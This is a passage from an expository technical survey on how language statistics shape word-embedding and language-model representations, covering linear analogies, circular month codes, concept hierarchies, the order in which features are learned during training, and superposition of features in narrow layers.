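The vectors come from eigenmodes, but this alone does not explain analogies. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) added a model of the text. In this model, a word is a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not royal, and each attribute affects the word's context independently of the others.

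In the simplest version, the two values of each attribute are equally common. If two words share an attribute of strength s, they appear together 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would. If they differ in it, the factor is 1 − s. Suppose there are only two attributes, royalty with a strength of 0.5 and sex with a strength of 0.2, and four words. The pairs involving "king" are then:

| Pair | Frequency relative to chance | PMI |
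|---|---|---|
| king, king | 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 | 0.588 |
| king, queen | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.182 |
| king, man | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | −0.511 |
| king, woman | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | −0.916 |

The logarithm turns these products into sums. Write r = 1 for royal words and −1 for the others, and f = 1 for female words and −1 for male ones. For any strength s, log(1 ± s) equals ½ log(1 − s²) ± atanh(s), where atanh(s) = ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]. Since atanh(0.5) = 0.549 and atanh(0.2) = 0.203, the PMI of any two of the four words is

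PMI = −0.164 + 0.549 r r′ + 0.203 f f′

The constant −0.164 is the same for every pair and cannot distinguish the words, so we can leave it out. The rest is exactly the inner product of two-dimensional vectors with coordinates √0.549 r and √0.203 f, or about 0.74 r and 0.45 f:

- king = (0.74, −0.45)
- queen = (0.74, 0.45)
- man = (−0.74, −0.45)
- woman = (−0.74, 0.45)

"King" minus "man" is (1.48, 0), and adding "woman" gives (0.74, 0.45), which is exactly "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. Korchinski and colleagues proved that such analogies are exact for any number of attributes of any strength. They remain exact when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, as royalty is in real text, because the imbalance only adds terms that depend linearly on each word's own attributes.

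The logarithm is essential to the result. If we factorize the frequency ratios instead of their logarithms, the product (1 + 0.5 r r′)(1 + 0.2 f f′) contains an extra term, 0.1 r r′ f f′. This term adds a coordinate of 0.32 for "queen" and "man" and −0.32 for "king" and "woman". "King" minus "man" plus "woman" is then −0.95 on that coordinate, while "queen" is 0.32, and the nearest of the four words is "king". The extra coordinate has the smallest eigenvalue, so vectors with fewer dimensions would drop it and the analogy would work again. With many attributes of very different strengths, however, such product terms can have larger eigenvalues than the weak attributes, and reducing the dimension cannot then remove them all without also losing those attributes.

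Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and Mikolov and colleagues' 19,544 analogy questions. As the model predicts, vectors from the logarithm of the ratios always gave higher accuracy than vectors from the ratios themselves. *What the Vec?* (2018) had traced analogies to linear relationships between projected rows of the PMI matrix, but Korchinski's model also predicts how accuracy changes with each added dimension.

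The model assumes a word for every combination of attributes, but real vocabularies have big gaps. Korchinski and colleagues therefore simulated 12 attributes, deleted 85% of the 4,096 possible words at random and added noise to the remaining statistics. Analogies still worked very well. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, while the eigenvalues of random noise grow only with the square root of that number, so attributes are easier to distinguish from noise in a large vocabulary.

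The same argument explains why analogies still work when the paired words never appear together. Korchinski and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed every sentence containing both words of pairs such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies still worked. Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test by setting the entries for such pairs to zero in the Wikipedia matrix, and accuracy fell only slightly. In their model, "king" and "queen" differ in how often they appear with every male or female word in the vocabulary. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and a matrix of 65,536 entries, and removing all the pairs that differ only in sex changes just 256 of those entries.

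Differences between real words are messier than in the model. For pairs such as "went" and "going", Karkada and colleagues found that the difference vectors shared a direction but also varied a lot, apparently at random. The shared direction was a mixture of a few large modes, many of them related to history or change over time. This structure is weaker than one clean mode for each attribute, but it is enough to answer most analogy questions.

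### What an analogy score measures

The standard way of scoring analogies makes parallelograms look more exact than they are. Mikolov and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right word was closest to the computed point, but they excluded the three words in the question from the search. In the four-word example with the extra coordinate, the point is closer to "king" than to "queen", but excluding "king", "man" and "woman" leaves only "queen", so the analogy counts as solved. The exclusion matters less in a large vocabulary, but "queen" could still be the closest remaining word mainly because it is close to "king". Korchinski and colleagues' formula includes the whole vocabulary in the search, so the perfect scores in their simulations do not depend on this exclusion.

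A score based on the closest word also ignores how far away that word is. Karkada and colleagues found that as the number of dimensions grows, the point for "Japan" plus "Paris" minus "France" can move further from "Tokyo" without the score falling. The extra dimensions also spread the other words apart, so fewer of them are near enough to be picked instead of "Tokyo".

Many of the test questions also reuse the same words. Mikolov and colleagues made about 2,500 of them by combining pairs from a single list of 68 American cities and their states, so a poor vector for one city makes many questions fail. They also counted synonyms as mistakes, which makes the scores too low. Analogy accuracy is useful for comparing two sets of vectors under the same rules, but testing whether four word vectors form a parallelogram requires measuring the distance between the predicted fourth corner and the actual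 word vector.

### Why the months form a circle

Some properties, such as the month of the year, have more than two values. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) began by observing that how often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, are about as strongly associated as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount barely changes their association.

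Number the months from j = 0 for January to j = 11 for December, and let C(m) be the entry of M for two months that are m steps apart. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. To see why, give each month the number cos(2πnj/12), which makes n full cycles in a year, and multiply this list by the matrix. Each month's new number is a weighted sum over all the months, in which the months m steps before and m steps after it have the same weight. Since cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b, the result is the same wave multiplied by a constant,

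λₙ = Σ C(m) cos(2πnm/12), summing over m from 0 to 11

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. If we subtract the average of the 12 vectors, the vector for month j is therefore

√(1/6) · [√λ₁ cos(2πj/12), √λ₁ sin(2πj/12), √λ₂ cos(4πj/12), √λ₂ sin(4πj/12), …]

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart. In units of the circle's radius, January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The later coordinates add faster waves, which bend the circle into further dimensions.

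We see mainly the circle because the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. If it falls by a factor of e about every two months, then in theory the variances of the first three pairs of waves are in a ratio of about 5:2:1.

Karkada and colleagues estimated the rate of decay from the text and compared the predicted shape with actual vectors. The months formed the expected circle both in vectors computed from Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. The researchers gave Gemma prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The theory correctly predicted the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute sizes, because the real matrix has many negative eigenvalues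 that the simple version of the theory ignores.

Years do not repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, not a circle. The vectors for 1700 to 2020 followed such a curve, with kinks at the two world wars, where heavy Wikipedia coverage breaks the symmetry. The waves also explain why a weighted sum of a few coordinates gives the approximate year. For the 48 contiguous US states, the largest modes varied slowly across the map, both in the word vectors and in Gemma. The researchers had to leave out Gemma's largest mode because it mainly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest.

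The months also form a circle without direct data on how often they appear together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the entries of M for pairs of months to zero, as if the months were statistically unrelated. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but that would be a bigger change, because it would also affect the months' associations with other words. With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors even came close to the values that the researchers had deleted.

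The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If many words are tied to a time of year, the season produces large modes across the whole vocabulary, and changing 144 entries barely affects them. In another test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The recovery depends on the vectors having a limited number of dimensions, because vectors with enough dimensions to match every entry would also reproduce the zeros.

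### Trees of concepts

Many concepts are special cases of broader ones. An owl is a kind of bird, and a bird is a kind of animal. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) applied the same method to such hierarchies from WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general and more specific ones. The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart and "bird" and "flower" are four. On Wikipedia, the average entry of M fell roughly exponentially as this distance grew.

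Consider a small tree in which "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Nava and Wyart's fitted curve is 1.967 · e^(−1.235 × distance). Filling in the 7 × 7 matrix with it gives these largest eigenvalues:

| What the mode encodes | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| What all seven words share | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
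| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |

The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the narrow ones because it covers more words that are associated with one another. Nava and Wyart proved that this coarse-to-fine order holds for binary trees of any depth as long as the association is positive and decreases with distance. Vectors with few dimensions would then separate plants from animals but not birds from fish.

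The researchers tested the prediction on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The main directions of the vectors computed from Wikipedia and of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors both matched the theory much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words.

This gives a different explanation for a pattern that Park and colleagues had found in language models, where the direction from "animal" to "bird" is nearly at right angles to the direction for "animal" itself. Park and colleagues argued that this arrangement is useful because a model can then change a bird into a fish without affecting whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart found almost the same angles in vectors that they built from the decay curve alone, so the pattern is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. They also conclude that usefulness does not drive the arrangement, which is harder to establish.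 Word statistics are sufficient to produce the angles, but training a transformer could still strengthen or change them for other reasons.

### Beyond pairs of words

All of these derivations start from counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other, and these counts ignore word order. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words at similar distances, so they have nearly the same effect on the vectors. Mikolov and colleagues described this as an inherent limitation, along with the difficulty of representing idioms. For example, combining "air" and "Canada" does not give the meaning of "Air Canada". They addressed this by finding common phrases and giving each its own vector. This works for names that appear often in the training text, but not for new sentences, whose meaning a model has to compute from their parts.

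The theory also gives each word a single vector. "May" is both a month and a verb, and its word vector is so far out of place that Karkada and colleagues left it out when they looked for the circle. In Gemma the problem disappears if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, and the circle becomes rounder from one layer to the next. No formula based on pairs of words predicts this, because it depends on how the attention heads and feed-forward layers process the rest of the prompt.

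There is also no proof yet that a transformer trained to predict the next token must learn these shapes. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that in a simplified model of next-token prediction, concepts emerge as the main components of the training statistics, much as they do in word2vec. For full transformers, the evidence is that Karkada and colleagues and Nava and Wyart found a match between predicted and measured shapes in models from a single family. Their theory would explain why transformers have these shapes available, for example when a model uses the circle of months to find the month five months after November.

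Eigenmodes are at right angles to one another, so vectors with d dimensions can hold at most d of them. Karkada and colleagues' word2vec vectors keep only the 200 largest modes. If a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, it has to store them in some other way.

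## The order in which features appear during training

Word2vec learns the largest modes of its co-occurrence matrix first. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) derives the same kind of order for a network that learns facts about plants and animals. Transformers also learn simple patterns before complicated ones, although the evidence on when individual features appear depends partly on the tools researchers use to find them.

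### Strong modes before weak ones

Saxe and colleagues' network has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. It receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as "can fly". The facts form a matrix with a row for each property and a column for each item, and this matrix is a sum of modes. Each mode links a pattern over the items to a pattern over the properties, and its singular value s measures the mode's strength.

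A slightly extended version of their example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one unique property (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The strongest mode, with s = √7 ≈ 2.65, encodes what all four share. The mode that separates animals from plants has s = √3 ≈ 1.73. The modes that separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose each have s = 1.

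A mode has to pass through both layers, so its learned strength a is the product of a weight in each layer. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Learning is therefore very slow while both are tiny, and it speeds up as they grow. If the two weights start out equal, then

da/dt = (2/τ) a(s − a)

where the constant τ depends on the learning rate. Starting from a small strength a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

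a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

With a₀ = 0.001, the modes reach these percentages of their final strength:

| Time, in units of τ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 7% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animals against plants | 2% | 37% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Canary against salmon | 1% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |
| Output for "a salmon can fly" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

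The last row should end at 0, since salmon cannot fly, but it rises before it falls. At time 3, the network has learned that salmon are animals but little about how salmon differ from canaries, so it partly attributes flying to both. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, for example that worms have bones.

A network with a single layer of weights has no such product. Starting from zero, each of its modes follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so all modes, strong or weak, reach half their final strength at 0.69τ. In this network, the output for "a salmon can fly" never rises. The steps therefore come from having two layers, and the data determine which mode is learned first.

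Networks learn broad distinctions first only if those distinctions are stronger than the narrow ones. Saxe and colleagues showed that this holds when properties pass down a branching tree with occasional random changes, but they also constructed hierarchies in which narrower distinctions are stronger. Nava and Wyart found that strength decreases from broad distinctions to narrow ones in Wikipedia, which suggests that real text meets the condition. However, they examined word vectors only after training.

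### From pairs of tokens to longer patterns

After "hot dog", the word "mustard" is more likely than "hot" and "dog" would suggest separately, so to predict it a transformer has to learn a three-way interaction between tokens as well as pairwise associations. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers learn such interactions later than pairwise ones.

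They first built simplified transformers whose depth limits the interactions they can represent. A model with n layers can represent interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, which is 3, 9 and 33 tokens for two, four and six layers. After training these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, they repeatedly replaced tokens in 620 test examples with samples from each model. This produced "clones" of the stories that keep only interactions up to that model's limit. One clone with three-way interactions contains the phrase "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

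Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in hidden words in the real stories, and measured its loss on the clones during training. The losses on all the clones fell together until about step 6,000. The loss on the three-way clone hardly changed after step 10,000, and the loss on the nine-way clone leveled off after step 30,000. The loss on the 33-way clone was still falling at step 100,000. A small model trained to predict the next token showed the same order.

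The leveling off is less direct evidence than it looks, because as a model gets better at predicting coherent stories, it may get worse at predicting incoherent ones, which could hide further progress on simple patterns. Rende and colleagues also could not rule out that their clones retained correlations from the real stories. An experiment on artificial data avoids both problems. When the data contained four-way interactions, the loss of a simplified three-layer model plateaued first at the level of the best pairwise approximation, then at that of the best three-way one. The weights changed first in the last layer, then in the middle layer, and then in the first.

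The amount of data also limits which patterns a model can learn. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, studied artificial languages with a hidden grammar, where correlations between more distant tokens reveal deeper levels of that grammar. In a small training set, correlations between nearby tokens are measurable, but sampling noise hides the distant ones. More examples therefore let a model represent deeper structure. Their theory also predicts how the benefit of more data depends on context length, which they confirmed on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia. The argument concerns the size of the training set rather than training time, but the two grow together when a model sees each text only once.

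Some abilities appear suddenly. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so that after "Ada Lovelace … Ada" the model predicts "Lovelace". In 2022, researchers reported that these heads form during a short period early in training, in language models of every size with more than one layer, and that the loss curve has a bump during the same period. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes this match in timing as an interesting coincidence.

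The products in Saxe and colleagues' network suggest one reason for the suddenness. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each token, and neither helps the predictions much until the other works. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* found evidence that simpler solutions can also delay the final one. Its transformers had to predict sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with different probabilities in every sequence. They first gave every token equal probability, then used how often each token had occurred in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to using how often each pair of adjacent tokens had occurred. In models that had to infer a task from examples, however, *Beyond Induction Heads* found several phases, each with its own circuit, rather than a single jump.

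### One dictionary for many checkpoints

The loss shows when a model improves, but not which features it has gained. Researchers identify these by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A sparse autoencoder can express one checkpoint's activations as sums of a few learned directions. But *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. Errors in matching features between checkpoints can therefore make a feature seem to appear or vanish.

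A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary of features for all the checkpoints. If x_c is checkpoint c's activation for a token, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b), summing over the checkpoints

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

All checkpoints share the vector f, which contains one strength for each feature. Each checkpoint has its own matrix D_c, whose columns are the feature directions at that point in training. Training brings each x̂_c close to x_c while penalizing the product of each feature's strength and the length of its direction at each checkpoint. If a feature does not help reconstruct x_c at an early checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there to almost nothing. The length of a feature's direction across checkpoints therefore tracks the feature's growth.

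Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this to three open models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer. To measure what a feature does, they used sentence beginnings such as "The octopi", which should continue with "have" and not "has". A feature's effect is the change in the model's preference for the correct verb when the feature is set to zero, which they estimated from gradients. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over three checkpoints. For Pythia, some of the shares were:

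| Feature | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word-piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

During training, detectors for particular word-pieces became less important, and features for grammatical classes became more important. Pythia's accuracy on these tests rose from about 50% after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion and then stayed level, but its features kept changing.

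As BLOOM trained, features for single languages lost influence and features shared across languages gained it. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a main-verb detector that worked only in English, but it had lost most of its effect by 55 billion. By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many more of their top ten features. Hindi shared fewer, and most of those detected punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as features merging across languages. The crosscoder shows changes in influence that are compatible with a merger, but it does not show that one feature turned into another.

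In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed training more closely, using 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models from step 0 to step 143,000. Some features existed in the random starting network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, when the directions of existing features also turned nearly at right angles to their earlier ones. By then the loss had already fallen steeply, as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of single tokens and adjacent pairs. This fits the order that Rende and colleagues found.

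After step 1,000, the order is looser. In the larger model, most features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But when a language model rated the complexity of 100 features, the correlation between a feature's complexity and the time of its peak was only 0.31. Complexity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

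### How much of the timing comes from the tool

The turning point near step 1,000 is probably real. Ge and colleagues found it again in two Pythia models with different random seeds, in a version of GPT-2, and with a crosscoder trained on different text. The token frequencies don't depend on a crosscoder. They also trained separate linear readouts at each checkpoint to detect when a feature was active. The longer a feature's direction was, the lower the readout's error tended to be (the average correlation was −0.87). But the crosscoder supplied the correct answers for these readouts, so the test confirms only that a checkpoint contains the information, not that the dictionary divides it into the right features.

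Other details of the growth curves are more doubtful. In GPT-2, features from the random starting network seemed to peak later than in Pythia. Ge and colleagues traced this to GPT-2's position vectors, which are so large at first that rescaling the activations to a standard size makes everything else look small. Their checkpoints are also unevenly spaced, with 20 of the 32 before step 10,000, so training the crosscoder favors features from early checkpoints. They found the same trends using every other checkpoint, but the proportion of early checkpoints was still about the same. With Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder for the three Pythia checkpoints, replacing the activations with reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at the first checkpoint and 0.54 at the last, so the crosscoder may miss more of the late features.

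In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used separate autoencoders for seven Pythia checkpoints and matched features that were active on the same tokens. They report that features appeared, disappeared and reorganized about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Much of this difference could come from the uneven spacing of the checkpoints. The first interval is 1,000 steps long, the second 9,000, and the others 23,000 to 40,000. If matching errors made the same number of features falsely appear new in every interval, the rate per step would be nine times lower in the second interval than in the first, and at least 23 times lower in the later ones.

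Stecher and colleagues also found that the set of tokens that activate a feature stabilizes early in training, while the feature's direction keeps changing. Their method of matching features between checkpoints favors this result, because it counts two features as the same only if they are active on similar tokens. A crosscoder cannot settle the question either, because it uses the same feature strengths for all checkpoints. In a separate test, they used features' activity at step 1,000 to predict which ones would persist. Given one feature that persisted and one that did not, the prediction ranked them correctly about 80% of the time.

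Estimates of when individual features appear are the least reliable. Ge and colleagues found three features in the smaller Pythia model that all responded to repeated text, each during a different part of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more features, although almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. They rarely saw such splitting, and mainly in features that are active very often. But these three contribute to induction, so some induction features that appeared late may be refinements of earlier ones.

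## How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

Word2vec keeps at most one mode per dimension, but a layer can store more features than it has dimensions if few features are active at once and the next layer reads them through a nonlinearity. The smallest example has two features and one dimension.

### Two features in one number

Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and store them both as

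h = x₁ − x₂

One output estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and another estimates x₂ as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. If neither is active, h is 0 and both outputs are correctly 0. But h is also 0 when both features are active, so both outputs are wrongly 0.

Suppose each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other. Both are active on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs, so the readout fails on one input in 400. This overall rate makes the readout look more reliable than it is, because both features are inactive on about 90% of inputs. When the first feature is active, the readout misses it 5% of the time. The readout's average squared error for x₁ is 0.0025, while the variance of x₁ is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so it explains about 95% of the variance.

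Without the ReLU, the best estimate of x₁ is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 when only the first feature is active and −0.45 when only the second is. This estimate leaves half the variance in x₁ unexplained, because the two features contribute equally to the variation in h and a linear readout can't remove the second one's contribution. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that the unexplained fraction stays at one half however rare the features are. A poor score for a linear readout therefore doesn't prove that a layer lacks a feature.

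An alternative is to store x₁ exactly and always output 0 for x₂. The squared errors of the two outputs then add up to 0.05 on average, compared with 0.005 for the shared code.

### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such codes. Their network compresses n features into d dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

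Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ for feature i, and the network uses the same direction to write the feature and to read it. Output i is therefore

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ xⱼ + bᵢ), summing over all j other than i

and the sum is the interference. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of

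L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors on feature i count. Since the researchers generate the features themselves, they know exactly what the network should represent, which nobody knows for a language model.

In one experiment, a model had to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without a ReLU, the model always stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other 15. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active, but as the features became sparser, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

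We can work out where the switch happens for two features in one dimension. Let each be active on a share q = 1 − S of inputs, and let their importances be 1 and I, with I no greater than 1. The network can drop the second feature (W = [1, 0]) or store both (W = [1, −1]):

- If it drops the second feature, the best it can do is output that feature's average. This costs I(q/3 − q²/4), the feature's variance times its importance.
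- If it stores both, with biases of zero, it makes errors only when both are active. Both outputs are then too low by the smaller of the two values, which costs (1 + I)q²/6 on average.

Storing both is better when

q < 4I/(2 + 5I)

If the features are equally important, this means each must be active on less than 57% of inputs. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the limit is 16%. At the limit, the better choice for the second weight jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues saw the same kind of abrupt switch in trained networks.

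The ReLU lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions because it can remove interference when a single feature is active. A feature whose direction has a negative overlap with the active one receives a negative input, which the ReLU sets to 0, the correct value. A negative bias can also remove a small positive overlap, although it weakens real signals too. A linear network can do neither, so every overlap adds to its loss. The remaining interference in the ReLU network comes mainly from inputs with several active features, which are rare when features are sparse.

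### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −½. If one feature is active at strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU recovers all three values exactly by setting the negative readings to zero. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions add up to zero. The activation is then the same as when no feature is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

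Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ ⟨Ŵᵢ, Wⱼ⟩², summing over all j, including i

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the triangle, each feature has D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. As the researchers varied the sparsity, the features clustered at a few such fractions, which correspond to regular shapes:

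| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The shapes lie in separate subspaces at right angles to each other, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own shape. Many of the shapes are also solutions to the physics problem of how electrons would spread out on a sphere as they repel one another.

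Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly specific to their toy model. The survey supports this, since a related model with a quadratic loss favors one large block of overlapping features, while the ReLU model forms small shapes. In both models, though, sparse features come to share dimensions.

### How much room different readouts need

The toy model minimizes average error. The width that Garg and colleagues found sufficient, proportional to k² log n, meets a stricter requirement. One fixed weighted sum per feature must come within ε of that feature's true value for every combination of at most k active features with values between −1 and 1.

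The proof chooses directions at random until every pair has an inner product smaller than ε/k. The k active features can then shift any reading by less than k × ε/k = ε. For a million features with 10 active and ε = 0.5, this argument requires about 22,000 dimensions. With 20 active, it requires about 88,000. With 10 active, the method uses fewer dimensions than giving each feature its own only when there are more than about 15,000 features.

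Garg and colleagues' lower bound holds for any choice of directions and readouts. The required width grows at least as fast as

(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

provided n is greater than 5k³/ε², which is 20,000 in the example. To see why, arrange the effect of every feature on every reading in an n × n table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table's rank (the number of independent rows) cannot exceed the width. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that if the rank is too low, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. With this many interfering pairs, some reading must have at least 2k features that each shift it by more than ε/k. At least k of those shift it in the same direction, and an input with exactly those k active produces an error greater than ε.

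Garg and colleagues proved that, for on/off features, a ReLU does not avoid this limit when k is less than √n. An increasing function such as the ReLU preserves the order of its inputs, so if its output separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the weighted sum would also separate them. In the two-feature example, the ReLU greatly reduced the average error but could not correct the one combination that fails.

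More elaborate readouts need far fewer dimensions. Results from compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, show that a width proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover every combination of k active features out of n exactly. The decoder finds the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the activation, a search that a single layer cannot run.

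A layer can also use fewer dimensions if occasional failures are acceptable. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) fixed a combination of k active features out of n and then drew the directions at random. A width proportional to k log n is then enough for weighted sums to read every feature correctly with high probability. With a million features, 10 active, ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's bound gives about 1,500 dimensions instead of 22,000. The width can be smaller because interference from 10 random directions mostly cancels out, whereas in the worst case it all adds up.

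| Goal | Readout | Width needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of k features | One weighted sum per feature | k² log n is enough, and little less will do |
| Every combination of k on/off features | Weighted sum, bias and an increasing function | Also nearly quadratic in k |
| Every combination, exactly | Search for the smallest consistent list | k log(n/k) is enough |
| A given combination, with high probability over random directions | One weighted sum per feature | k log n is enough |

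These theorems show what is possible, and three of the four rows allow us to choose the directions. None of them guarantees that training will find a good arrangement. A language model may not need the worst-case guarantee, since most combinations of features never occur in text and a model can tolerate small errors. However, the features that do occur together are not a random selection, so Vompa's bound may not apply directly.

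### When some features get no direction

If a layer is too narrow, the toy model leaves some features out even when all of them are equally important and equally frequent. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained it on 10,000 such features, with about 50 active at a time. At small widths, the features split into one group with directions of substantial length and another with directions of almost zero length. As the width increased, the second group shrank and then disappeared. The first group always contained more features than the layer had dimensions, so there was superposition both before and after the second group disappeared.

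The transition results from a trade-off. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount, whatever the width. Storing it exposes it to interference from the other active features, and the squared inner product of two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. If all 10,000 features are stored, the typical interference is about 0.8 at a width of 100 and 0.24 at a width of 1,000, while an active feature has an average strength of 1. By comparing the two costs, Guo and colleagues estimated that storing everything becomes worthwhile at a width proportional to

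k log(n/k)

where k is now the average number of active features. Below this width, the loss is roughly proportional to k and depends little on the width. Well above it, doubling the width halves the loss, and doubling k roughly quadruples it.

This is the same formula as for compressed sensing, although the network reads each feature with only a weighted sum and a ReLU. The formula is consistent with the quadratic bound because the toy model minimizes average error, which allows it to fail on unlucky combinations of features. The derivation is an approximation rather than a proof, since it treats interference as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, but it matched the trained networks well.

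Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others. The network stored the frequent features first and gave them more room. It needed a greater width to store every feature than when all were equally frequent, but its loss was lower. They tested only moderate differences in frequency. Word frequencies, and probably those of many other features of language, vary far more.

### When interference helps

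The features discussed so far have been independent, so interference between them is only noise. But a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December, so some interference from "December" in the reading for "Christmas" is evidence that Christmas is present.

Two features that always appear together at the same strength x can share one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. The activation is then √2 x, and each feature's reading is √2 x/√2 = x, the correct value. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature. The squared weights add up to 1, while two separate directions of length 1 would bring the total to 2, so weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, favors sharing.

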